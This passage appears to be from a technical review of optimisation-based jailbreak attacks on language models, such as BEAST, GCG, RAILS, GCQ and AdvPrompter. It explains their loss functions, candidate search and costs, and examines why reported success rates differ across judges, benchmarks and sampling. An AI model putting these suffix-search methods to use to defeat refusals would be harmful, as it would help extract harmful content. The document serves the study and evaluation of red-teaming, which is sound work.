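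In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) ran GCG 800 times against Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 on 50 harmful requests and labelled every response by hand. They counted a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, for different reasons. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but usually started with the target string and then gave an incomplete or useless answer.

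Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer outright refusals, but the overall failure rate stayed above 80% because more answers were incomplete or off topic. Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the target string, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. This eliminated outright refusals but did not raise the success rate much. A better search could not have fixed this, because prefilling already achieves the lowest possible loss.

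The usual target can also be hard to reach. Llama-3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", and changing only that word in the target gave lower losses and more successes. Zhu and colleagues went on to choose targets for each model by two criteria: the model should often give a full answer after the opening, and the opening should already be fairly likely. Their loss can also combine several openings by adding up their probabilities before taking the logarithm:

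loss = −log( P(opening 1) + P(opening 2) + … )

With the new targets, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. A measured success rate therefore depends on the choice of target as well as on the model and the search method.

Some suffixes do more than make the opening words likely. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examined more than 1,000 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2. Many of them made prefilling work better, even though prefilling already supplies the opening words.

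### The auto-regressive loss

The ordinary loss, an average over the target's tokens, has another weakness. It scores each token as if the model had already produced the earlier ones, so a suffix can score well on later tokens even if the model would never produce the first.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) addresses this with RAILS, a search that replaces suffix tokens at random and needs only the model's logits. If greedy decoding would depart from the target at some position, the auto-regressive loss in RAILS gives every later token a fixed penalty of 100 instead of its negative logprob.

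The example below splits the target "Sure, here is" into three tokens and uses made-up probabilities for three suffixes. With suffix B, each target token is the model's most likely choice, but with A and C, the most likely first token is "Sorry".

| Suffix | P("Sure,") | P("here") after "Sure," | P("is") after "Sure, here" | Ordinary loss | Auto-regressive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 67.43 |
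| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.07 | 67.20 |

For A, the three ordinary terms are 2.303, 0.051 and 0.051, which average 0.80. The auto-regressive loss keeps the first term and replaces the other two with 100, for an average of 67.43. The ordinary loss ranks A first, although under greedy decoding A leads to a refusal and B to the target. The auto-regressive loss ranks B first. It also ranks C above A, because C makes "Sure," more likely and A's high-probability later tokens don't lower the loss until the first token matches. RAILS weights the auto-regressive loss at 0.9 and the ordinary loss at 0.1, so later tokens still have a small effect.

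The advantage depends on how the model chooses tokens. If it samples at a temperature of 1, A produces the full target 9% of the time and B 8%, so the ordinary loss ranks them correctly.

The new auto-regressive loss made little difference. On Llama-2-7B, the full RAILS method succeeded on 80% of requests, compared with 77% without this loss. Keeping many candidates from the search and testing their complete answers with a classifier mattered far more. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues, since the auto-regressive loss makes the target string more likely to appear but does not affect what follows it.

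### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model first writes a stretch of reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, and then its answer. The first generated tokens are therefore no longer the start of the answer, and the probability of a target string there depends on the reasoning in between:

P(answer starts with target) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(target | reasoning), summing over every possible reasoning text

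No attacker can compute this sum, and even a rough estimate takes a lot of computation. At its default settings, BEAST scores 8,775 candidates per request. Sampling just one 500-token reasoning text for each would take about 4.4 million forward passes.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) judged this infeasible when they ran GCG on reasoning models in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They placed the target string where the reasoning begins, so that the model would write a harmful answer in place of its reasoning. Whether that position is a good one depends on where in the output the refusal is determined.

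In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, sampling five reasoning texts per prompt and five answers per reasoning text. Answers that shared a reasoning text varied much less in whether they complied than answers that shared only the prompt, so the reasoning partly determined the outcome. The researchers then examined prompts where the reasoning was decisive. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 (out of 1). A target string at the start of the reasoning could therefore work against such a model, but its exact wording would matter greatly. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to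 reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined gradually, so there are no obvious opening words for an attacker to target.

Other models lose the refusal at the end of their reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal states. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

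Brůna and colleagues also tested supplying harmful reasoning, a compliant opening or both. Reasoning alone had almost no effect on any of the three models. Combined with the fixed opening, it raised success from 19% to 65% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78% to 99% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 1%. They suggest that a refusal could still naturally follow the supplied reasoning, which ended with a complete sentence, whereas the opening stopped mid-sentence. For these models, the first words of the answer still mattered most, and those words are the hardest to score in a suffix search.

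However, reasoning doesn't reliably protect against malicious suffixes. In *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), attacks using such suffixes succeeded 29.9% of the time on reasoning models and 7.7% of the time on non-reasoning models.

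## How well has beam search worked, and what do the numbers measure?

Sadasivan and colleagues reported in 2024 that BEAST had an attack success rate of 89% against Vicuna-7B after one minute of search per request. In January 2026, Nurlanov and colleagues listed 12.2% for the same attack on the same version of the model. The two studies used different requests and judged the answers differently, so neither figure alone measures the attack's strength.

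### The original experiments

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked seven open models with the first 100 requests in AdvBench. Each search ran on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory and stopped after one or two minutes. The researchers then sampled five answers to the finished prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained none of 29 refusal phrases.

The table gives their success rates in percent. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target model's answers. The "no attack" column gives the rate for the plain request. GCG's code did not work with Falcon.

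| Model | No attack | BEAST, 1 min | GCG, 1 min | PAIR, 1 min | BEAST, 2 min | GCG, 2 min | PAIR, 2 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7 | 89 | 58 | 46 | 96 | 92 | 56 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 82 | 26 | 44 | 93 | 58 | 64 |
| Mistral-7B | 43 | 83 | 72 | 60 | 87 | 82 | 62 |
| Guanaco-7B | 93 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Falcon-7B | 97 | 100 | – | 98 | 100 | – | 100 |
| Pythia-7B | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
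| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia complied with 93% to 99% of the requests without a suffix, so an attack could add at most 7 points, and their results are weak evidence of how well it works. Mistral complied with 43% without one, and BEAST added 40 points in one minute. The clearest evidence for the attack comes from the two Vicuna models, which rarely complied without a suffix. Llama-2 refused every plain request, and BEAST got it to comply with only 9 in one minute and 12 in two minutes.

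BEAST's advantage was mostly its speed, so the comparison depends on the time limit. On Vicuna-7B, BEAST led GCG by 31 points after one minute and by 4 after two, which is a difference of four requests. GCG was also limited to 200 search steps instead of its original 500. A method that evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm succeeded on 10% of requests in one minute, 24% in two, and 100% with no limit. Without a limit, it took 2.87 minutes per request, while BEAST took 2.65 minutes and succeeded on 98%, but the genetic method also relied on paid access to GPT-4. With its smallest beam, BEAST reached 66% on Vicuna-7B in ten seconds.

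On Llama-2, BEAST worked on almost every request for fake news but on few other requests. In the published example, the suffix turns a request for a false story about a political candidate into a request for an April Fools' joke, and the model responds with a story about a faked alien invasion. The response counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though the suffix changed the request.

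Checking for refusal phrases doesn't show whether an answer is useful, so Sadasivan and colleagues also showed paid online workers 50 attacked prompts with Vicuna-7B's answers. Five workers judged whether each answer gave the information requested. They found a successful jailbreak 96% of the time, close to the 98% from phrase matching. This is good evidence that most of the counted successes on Vicuna-7B were real answers. The check did not cover Llama-2 or the other models, whose answers may be less useful.

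The shared suffixes described earlier were each built from ten requests. On eighty new requests, they succeeded on average 84% of the time for Vicuna-7B and 68% for Vicuna-13B, compared with 95% and 80% on the requests used in the search. With a beam of 10 instead of 15, the rates on new requests were 79% and 48%. An attacker can therefore reuse the suffix from one search on many requests, at least against a model as weakly defended as Vicuna.

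### Refusal phrases, judges and repeated answers

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the judge matters. It scored eight other attacks on Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests and three judges. The first judge looked for refusal phrases, and the second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger language model applying the StrongREJECT rubric, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the answer is.

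Translating the request into a rarely used language succeeded in 96.0% of cases when judged by refusal phrases but in 2.7% when judged by the rubric. In 31 of its 50 selected answers, Vicuna only translated the request back into English. GCG's success rate fell less under the rubric, from 90% to 34% on Vicuna and from 34% to 18% on Llama-2. The classifier was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the rubric, so a lower success rate is not necessarily more accurate. For example, an attack that wraps requests in science fiction had a success rate of 0% by the classifier and 37% by the rubric.

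The number of answers matters too. If each answer to a prompt has an independent probability *p* of counting as a success, the chance that at least one of *K* answers does is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each answer has a 36% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *K* = 5 answers succeeds is 89%. The BEAST figure of 89% could therefore come from prompts that each produced a refusal about two times in three, or from prompts that nearly always worked on 89 requests and never on the other 11.

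Sampling many answers per request can produce high success rates without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2 each of the 50 unchanged requests 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% whether judged by refusal phrases or by the rubric. With 100 answers, it was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. The researchers also read the answers by hand and estimated 42%. Some of the counted successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

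A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated answers. If a judge wrongly passes 4% of failed answers and its errors are independent, a prompt that never works has an 18% chance of passing at least once in five answers. A fair comparison would sample as many answers to the unchanged request as to the attacked one, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

### Re-tests that judge complete answers

Boreiko and colleagues ran BEAST on 300 HarmBench requests with its default beam of 15 and 40-token suffixes, but no time limit. They gave each model Llama-2's system prompt, which includes an instruction to answer safely. The system text in the original paper's Vicuna examples specifies only "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". They used a HarmBench classifier to judge whether the model had complied with each request, based on one answer of up to 512 tokens.

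BEAST succeeded on 3% of the requests for Llama-2-7B, 2% for Llama-3-8B, 0% for Gemma-7B and 32% for Vicuna-13B, compared with 36%, 9%, 14% and 70% for GCG. The one-minute result on Vicuna-13B was the reverse, with BEAST at 82% and GCG at 26%. GCG benefits more from additional time because it can keep revising every token. The re-test also changed the judge, requests and system prompt at the same time, which may have contributed to the reversal.

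BEAST's 2% and 3% on the Llama models may come entirely from classifier errors. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 92% of the time. It counted 4% of failed answers as successes and missed 18% of successful ones, so an attack that never worked would score about 4%. These errors cannot explain the fall on Vicuna, because a true rate of 30% would still score about 27%.

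Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) give the most direct comparison of judges on BEAST in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*. They attacked four models on all 520 AdvBench requests and on 320 from HarmBench, sampled one answer each, and scored the same answers in two ways. One score checked for refusal phrases. The other counted a success only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both classified the answer as harmful. The rates below are percentages.

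| Model | AdvBench, refusal phrases | AdvBench, two judges | HarmBench, refusal phrases | HarmBench, two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24.4 | 24.6 | 69.4 | 43.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4 | 5.6 | 39.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 4.6 | 53.4 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.1 | 15.2 | 68.4 | 16.9 |

On AdvBench, matching refusal phrases gave an attack success rate for Qwen3 six times as high as the judges did. The two methods agree on Vicuna's AdvBench rate, but this may be a coincidence, because phrase matching can overestimate or underestimate success. With a different attack on Qwen3, phrase matching gave 38.7% and the judges gave 72.7%.

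The success rate also depends on the requests. Judged by refusal phrases, the rate on Vicuna was 24% on AdvBench and 69% on HarmBench, with the same attack, model and sampling settings. Li and colleagues resampled the requests to get a 95% interval of 21% to 28% for the judges' AdvBench rate on Vicuna. That interval does not include the variation between runs of the search, which arises because BEAST samples its tokens at random.

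In the comparison by Nurlanov and colleagues, a classifier also judged complete answers to HarmBench requests. BEAST's success rate was 0% on Llama-2-7B, 4.9% on Llama-3-8B, 12.2% on Vicuna-7B, 26.8% on Baichuan2-7B and 92.6% on Qwen-7B. The table doesn't include rates for the unchanged requests, so part of the Qwen-7B result may come from requests the model would have answered anyway, as with Guanaco in the original experiments.

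The source of these BEAST figures is unclear. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute their baselines to the HarmBench paper and to Boreiko and colleagues. Some figures for other attacks match those sources, such as GCG's 9% on Llama-3-8B. But Boreiko and colleagues reported 3% and 2% for BEAST on the two Llama models, and did not test Vicuna-7B, Qwen or Baichuan2. The BEAST percentages fit, to within rounding, 0, 2, 5, 11 and 38 successes out of 41 requests, so they may come from separate runs on a small set, while other figures in the same table come from 300 requests. If the set had 41 requests, the 95% interval around Vicuna's 12.2% would run from about 5% to 26%.

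Other studies also change the attack's settings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) used k1 = 64, k2 = 16 and a suffix of 20 tokens. By the earlier formula, that takes 20,673 forward passes, more than twice the original number, for a suffix half as long. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) ran a group of attacks, including BEAST, on 300 requests. It generated one greedy answer per prompt and counted a success only when two separate classifiers both flagged the answer. Each choice is reasonable, but the resulting success rates are not comparable.

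The same attack with the same settings can score differently in different software. *AdversariaLLM*, the toolbox that checks whether a user could type a given token sequence, corrected how programs split text into tokens and build the chat template. These corrections raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B by up to 28%, with the same model weights, requests and algorithm. *AdversariaLLM* also includes BEAST, which depends on the same steps, but reports no scores for it. Boreiko and colleagues found that generating answers in batches with one common number format could sharply lower the success of suffix attacks.

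### Why Vicuna scores 89% in one study and 12% in another

The table collects the results for BEAST on Vicuna models.

| Study | Vicuna model | Requests | Answers per prompt | Judge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | 7B, version 1.5 | 100 from AdvBench | 5 | refusal phrases | 89% |
| Li and colleagues | 7B, version 1.3 | 520 from AdvBench | 1 | refusal phrases | 24% |
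| Li and colleagues | 7B, version 1.3 | 320 from HarmBench | 1 | two judges | 44% |
| Boreiko and colleagues | 13B | 300 from HarmBench | 1 | classifier | 32% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues | 7B, version 1.5 | HarmBench, probably 41 | not stated | classifier | 12% |

The number of answers per prompt could account for a large part of the gap between the first two rows, which use the same benchmark and the same kind of judge. The first row has five answers per prompt and the second has one. If every answer in the second row had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of five answers would succeed for 75% of prompts. That percentage would be lower if some requests were much easier than others. The rest of the gap has to come from something else, such as the model version, the attack's settings, or the choice of the first 100 requests.

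The judge probably matters less for Vicuna than for other models. The human check supported the phrase-based rate, as did both judges on AdvBench. On HarmBench, the judges lowered Vicuna's rate from 69% to 44%, a large drop but proportionally much smaller than Llama-2's, from 39% to 8%. Vicuna tends to give the requested answer once it stops refusing, whereas the other models often produce text that is neither a refusal nor useful.

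The search budget does not help explain the gap. Boreiko and colleagues removed the time limit, which should have made BEAST stronger, but still found a lower rate. Their system prompt, however, makes the attack harder because it explicitly instructs the model to refuse.

Even the compliance rate without an attack varies between studies. Sadasivan and colleagues found that Vicuna-7B complied with 7% of plain AdvBench requests, while Nguyen and colleagues found 30% when they took one answer per request and checked it for refusal phrases. No study has varied these conditions one at a time for BEAST, so it is unknown how many percentage points each contributes. BEAST was consistently weak against Llama-2 and Llama-3 in the re-tests, with every rate based on complete answers below 10%.

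### Making a chatbot answer questions badly

Sadasivan and colleagues tested the version of BEAST that maximises the perplexity of the model's own answer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Three paid workers compared each answer with the correct one.

Human workers judged 62.67% of Vicuna-7B's answers correct without the suffix and 48% with it. For Llama-2-7B, the rate fell from 59% to 47%. GPT-4, as a second judge, also found a fall for both models, from 53.5% to 33% for Vicuna and from 44.5% to 31.5% for Llama-2. The workers and GPT-4 disagreed much more about relevance. The workers rated 78% of Vicuna's answers under attack as relevant to the original question, while GPT-4 rated only 45.5% as relevant.

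Some of the accuracy is lost because the suffix changes the question. In one published example, the question is whether rats are good at cooking. The suffix adds that the answer is yes and mentions a rat that wins cooking awards, and Llama-2 replies in the voice of a fictional chef. That reply is wrong for the original question but sensible for the longer prompt. The baseline was the plain question, not the question with a random suffix of the same length, so the result does not separate the effect of the search from that of adding distracting text.

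### Detecting training data

The third use is membership inference, which means detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. One existing method measures the text's perplexity, which tends to be lower for training data. Another, Min-k%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Sadasivan and colleagues used BEAST to extend each text by up to 25 tokens before applying these methods. They expected that a low-perplexity continuation would be easier to find for a text the model had trained on. The minus sign noted earlier in the printed objective is probably a mistake, because the formula for the TruthfulQA attack has the same sign even though that attack aims to raise perplexity.

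The researchers tested seven models on 100 Wikipedia texts and measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen other text. Random guessing scores 50%. Adding BEAST raised the average score from 58.6% to 59.9% for perplexity and from 56.4% to 59.1% for Min-k%. On Llama-2-7B, however, it lowered the Min-k% score from 69.7%, the best result of any method on any model, to 58.3%. On the other six models, it raised the Min-k% score by an average of 5 points.

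These gains are small for a sample of 100 texts. All the averages are below 60%, too close to guessing for anyone to rely on the verdict for a single text. A stricter measure is the share of training texts a method finds while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Guessing would find 5%. With BEAST, this share rose from 6.3% to 8.3% for perplexity and fell from 8.3% to 6.6% for Min-k%.

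## Which other attacks use only token probabilities, and what is lost without gradients?

BEAST rarely succeeded against Llama-2 and Llama-3 in the re-tests, but other gradient-free attacks have done far better on the same models. These attacks follow the same cycle as BEAST and GCG: propose candidate suffixes, score them on the target model, and keep the best. They differ in where the candidates come from and how they are scored. GCG uses a gradient to choose its candidates, so what an attacker loses without one depends on how good those candidates are.

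### What one backward pass provides

A 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single-token replacements. One forward pass gives the exact loss for one replacement, while one backward pass gives a rough estimate of the loss for all 640,000.

Inside the model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each token. The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the embedding at each position. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write GCG's estimate for a replacement as

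estimated change in loss = (embedding of new token − embedding of current token) · gradient at that position

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token is "cake" at (1, 1), and the gradient there is (2, −1). For "pie" at (0.5, 1.5), the estimate is (−0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) = −1.5. For "gravel" at (−1, 3), it is (−2 × 2) + (2 × −1) = −6. The estimate favours "gravel" because it lies further from "cake" in the same direction, but the gradient describes the loss only close to "cake". A forward pass might show that "pie" lowers the loss and "gravel" raises it.

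GCG therefore uses the estimates only to cut the 640,000 replacements to a shortlist of 5,120, or 0.8%, and runs forward passes on 512 of those. Scoring all 640,000 exactly to choose a single replacement would take 2.5 times as many forward passes as an entire GCG run. An attack without gradients has to pick its 512 candidates some other way, most simply at random. Finding good candidates without gradients is harder with a larger vocabulary. Qwen-7B's 151,643 tokens allow about 3 million replacements, but GCG still needs only one backward pass to estimate their effects.

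How much the lack of gradients matters depends on how rare useful replacements are. Suppose 1 replacement in 200 lowers the loss. Then 512 random replacements include 2.6 useful ones on average, and the chance that they include none is 0.995^512, or about 8%. If 1 in 50 on the gradient's shortlist is useful, 512 draws from it include about 10 useful ones, and the best of 10 usually lowers the loss more than the best of 2 or 3. With these made-up numbers, a random search still makes progress at most steps, but more slowly.

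GCG's gradient estimates of which token replacements will help are noisy. Cardoso and colleagues tested them while searching for text that activates a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B, drawing replacements from the top 1,024 of GCG's ranking. Within that range, a better rank barely raised the chance that a replacement improved the text. However, the best ranks held a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient occasionally finds an unusually good token. It also ranked too low some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, that the model's next-token distribution proposed.

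### Random search on one token

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses the simplest search. It starts with a 25-token suffix. Each step changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position and keeps the change only if it raises the logprob of one target token, such as "Sure", at the start of the answer. A run has up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts, though one run was usually enough.

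Each step needs one logprob at one position, so this score takes the least computation of any attack discussed here. The score ignores everything after the first token. In the earlier example with three suffixes, it would rank B first, then C, then A. The auto-regressive loss in RAILS gives the same order.

The starting point matters a lot. Andriushchenko and colleagues often searched for a suffix on an easier request first and then started from that suffix on harder ones, which raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries. They call this self-transfer.

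They report a 100% attack success rate on 50 AdvBench requests for Llama-2 in three sizes, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, counting only answers that GPT-4 scored 10 out of 10. But they placed the suffix inside a long handwritten template, and wrote a different template for some models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template reached 100% without any search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, tested the same template on Gemma-3-12B and attributed its success mainly to the wording, not to the optimised suffix. Nurlanov and colleagues add that the attack reads complete answers and uses a judge to choose prompts during the search. The 100% rate therefore doesn't measure what random search on a logprob achieves alone.

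### RAILS

RAILS has no handwritten template and starts from random text. At each iteration, it makes 1,024 variants of the current suffix by swapping tokens at random, scores each with the weighted mix of losses described earlier, and continues from the best variant. It also records every candidate and its loss.

The history is useful because a suffix with a low loss often fails to produce a harmful answer. After the search, RAILS takes 100 candidates from the history. Half have the lowest loss, and half are the best suffixes from randomly chosen iterations. The second half adds variety, since the lowest-loss suffixes tend to be near copies of one another and fail together. Choosing candidates this way raised the success rate in validation to 86%, from about 78% when Nurlanov and colleagues chose only by low loss.

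The model then writes answers to the 100 candidates, and a classifier picks out the prompts that worked. RAILS tries up to 20 of these in the final attack, and a separate classifier judges the results.

Nurlanov and colleagues measured how much each part contributes on Llama-2-7B. Every version had 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix. Plain local search, which uses the ordinary loss and tries a single prompt, succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests, compared with 45 ± 5% for GCG. The difference is within the margins, so replacing GCG's gradient with random swaps lowered the success rate little or not at all in this test.

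The full method reached 80 ± 2%, and 78 ± 3% when it tried only one prompt at the end. The auto-regressive loss adds little, so most of the gain comes from choosing among stored candidates by running a classifier on their complete answers, which doesn't depend on logits. An attacker could select among the suffixes that GCG tests in the same way, but the experiment did not include this. The 80% and 45% results used different ways of choosing the final prompt, so the gap between them doesn't show that random swaps beat gradients.

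At its largest setting for a single model, RAILS scores 600 × 1,024 = 614,400 candidates, about 66 times the 9,361 forward passes of a default BEAST run and 2.4 times the evaluations of a full GCG run. The model must then generate 100 answers, which would add 51,200 tokens if each were 512 tokens long.

The attack needs far less computation if it stops at the first success. On Vicuna-7B, the first success came after 12 iterations on average, or about 12,300 candidates, which is close to the computation BEAST uses. It took 61 iterations on Llama-3-8B and 173 on Llama-2-7B, or about 62,000 and 177,000 candidates. Stopping early also requires checking answers during the search, which adds computation. BEAST's low success rates on the Llama models may partly reflect its small budget, since the largest BEAST search described earlier took only 20,673 passes.

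### Query-based coordinate search

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), an attack on a model whose weights the attacker does not have. GCQ keeps GCG's final step, which chooses among candidates and needs no gradients. A second model that the attacker runs locally, called the proxy, shortlists the candidates.

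Each step of GCQ takes the best suffix found so far and makes 8,192 random single-token replacements. A proxy model scores all of them, and only the 32 best go to the target model. GCQ stores the 128 best suffixes it has seen, which lets it skip part of the scoring. The loss is a sum of negative logprobs, so it can only grow as GCQ adds more target tokens. If a candidate's loss after three tokens is already higher than the worst stored suffix's loss, GCQ can discard the candidate without scoring the remaining tokens. This reduced the cost of the attack by about 30%.

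The task was harder than an ordinary jailbreak because the model had to reproduce a specified harmful string exactly under greedy decoding. A genetic method designed for jailbreaks succeeded on only 1 of 574 strings on Vicuna-7B. With Mistral-7B as the proxy, GCQ succeeded on 86.0% of the strings against a GPT-3.5 Turbo completion model. It cost at most 20 cents per string and $80 for the whole experiment. OpenAI has since changed the interface that allowed this scoring.

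That result depends heavily on the starting suffix. Hayase and colleagues filled the suffix with repeated copies of the target string, which the model tends to continue. This produced 161 of the strings, or 28%, without any search. When they started from random tokens instead, GCQ succeeded on only 2 of the first 20 strings. GCQ also did better on short targets, succeeding on 97.9% of those up to 20 tokens, the length of the suffix, and on a much smaller share of longer ones. With a 40-token suffix and a larger budget, it succeeded on all 39 of the long targets it had previously failed on.

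In Hayase and colleagues' experiments on open models, scoring on the target made the attack possible, and a better shortlist roughly doubled its success. The target, Vicuna-7B, scored a shortlist chosen using the proxy's gradients. The attack produced 79.1% of the strings when Vicuna-7B was also the proxy and 38.8% when the proxy was Vicuna-13B. None of the suffixes they optimised entirely on Vicuna-13B worked on Vicuna-7B.

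They also tested a version with no proxy and no gradients, because they consider the gradient "a rather weak signal". This version tries one random replacement at each position, then makes further replacements only where the loss fell most. On Vicuna-7B, it needed about 30% fewer loss queries than the original GCG to reach the same success rate.

However, the gain came from the new way of choosing a position. When Hayase and colleagues combined that rule with gradients, the attack needed about half as many queries as the original GCG. Gradients still saved roughly a third of the queries compared with using the rule without them.

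### AdvPrompter

The attacks so far run a new search for each request. In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) instead train a language model to write suffixes, so that most of the work happens once. They start with the pretrained Llama-2-7B and alternate between two stages. First, a beam search finds a good suffix for each training request. Then they train the model to produce those suffixes itself.

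The beam search is similar to BEAST's. It keeps 4 partial suffixes, samples 48 possible next tokens for each, and scores every extension on the target model. The tokens come from the writer, while BEAST takes them from the target. The score has two parts:

- The first is the negative logprob of the target string. It gives the first token a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, to emphasise the opening words.
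- The second is a penalty for text that a pretrained model finds unlikely, which keeps the suffixes readable.

The search then draws the next 4 partial suffixes at random, favouring low scores, whereas BEAST always keeps the lowest-scoring ones. As training goes on, the suffix-writing model's likely tokens become better candidates, so earlier searches provide some of the guidance that a gradient would give. Early in training, the search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a gradient-based method that also aims for readable text, but later it matched and sometimes beat AutoDAN. Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients from the target are not crucial, especially when the attacker wants readable suffixes, because readability already rules out most of the vocabulary.

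Nurlanov and colleagues describe BEAST as beam search guided by an auxiliary model that proposes token substitutions. Standard BEAST samples candidates from the target model and only appends tokens. Getting candidates from an auxiliary model is closer to AdvPrompter.

Training AdvPrompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took about 16 hours on two A100 GPUs. Writing a suffix then took 1 to 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes or more for the gradient-based searches in the same study. Training runs one search per request in each round, and a search for a 30-token suffix scores 48 + 29 × 4 × 48 = 5,616 candidates. With 312 training requests and 10 rounds, the total is about 17.5 million candidates, roughly the number scored in 68 full GCG runs. AdvPrompter could therefore save an attacker a lot of time over hundreds of requests, but it would save none over a handful.

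Paulus and colleagues tested AdvPrompter on unseen AdvBench requests, checking answers for refusal phrases. On Vicuna-7B, one suffix per request succeeded 33.4% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeded for 87.5% of requests. GCG reached 99.1% with one suffix, but it ran a separate search for each request. On Llama-2-7B, AdvPrompter reached 1.0% with one suffix and 7.7% with ten. Pretraining it on suffixes found for Vicuna-13B raised these rates to 12.5% and 46.1%, compared with 23.7% for GCG with one suffix. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered success rates for all methods by 10 to 15%.

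The suffixes were far more readable than GCG's. Their average perplexity was 12 for the writer trained on Vicuna-7B and over 90,000 for GCG.

The table compares the designs. Costs are for one request unless stated otherwise.

| Attack | Where candidates come from | How the search scores them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | shortlist from the target's gradient | logprob of the target string | 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes |
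| BEAST | the target's own next-token distribution | perplexity of the target string | 9,361 forward passes |
| Random search, Andriushchenko and colleagues | random changes to a few neighbouring tokens | logprob of one target token | up to 10,000 candidates per run, up to 10 restarts |
| RAILS | random token swaps | weighted mix of two losses, then a classifier on complete answers | up to 614,400 candidates and 100 answers |
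| GCQ | random replacements, filtered by a proxy model | logprob of the target string | 32 candidates per step on the target and 8,192 on the proxy, $80 for 574 strings |
| AdvPrompter | a model trained to write suffixes | weighted logprob of the target string, plus readability | 16 hours of training, then 1 to 2 seconds per suffix |

### Optimised suffixes against random ones

A search should at least beat random text. Ciosek and colleagues tested this by adding one suffix of tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary to each of 320 HarmBench requests. They compared these random suffixes with a short GCG run of 25 steps, using a classifier to judge complete answers. On Qwen2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded on 5.9% of requests and GCG on 49.4%. On Llama-2-7B, the rates were 8.1% and 17.2%.

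The random suffixes probably did not help. In another experiment, the same researchers excluded requests that the models already answered without an attack, which were 26 of 320 (8.1%) for Qwen2.5 and 40 of 320 (12.5%) for Llama-2. Both rates are slightly higher than those with random suffixes. By this measure, GCG's short run on Llama-2 added only about 5 points to the rate for unchanged requests.

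Li and colleagues measured an 8.1% success rate for BEAST on Llama-2-7B, using two judges. Random suffixes had the same rate here, and both tests used 320 HarmBench requests. The judges and prompts differed, so the match doesn't prove that BEAST had no effect in their test.

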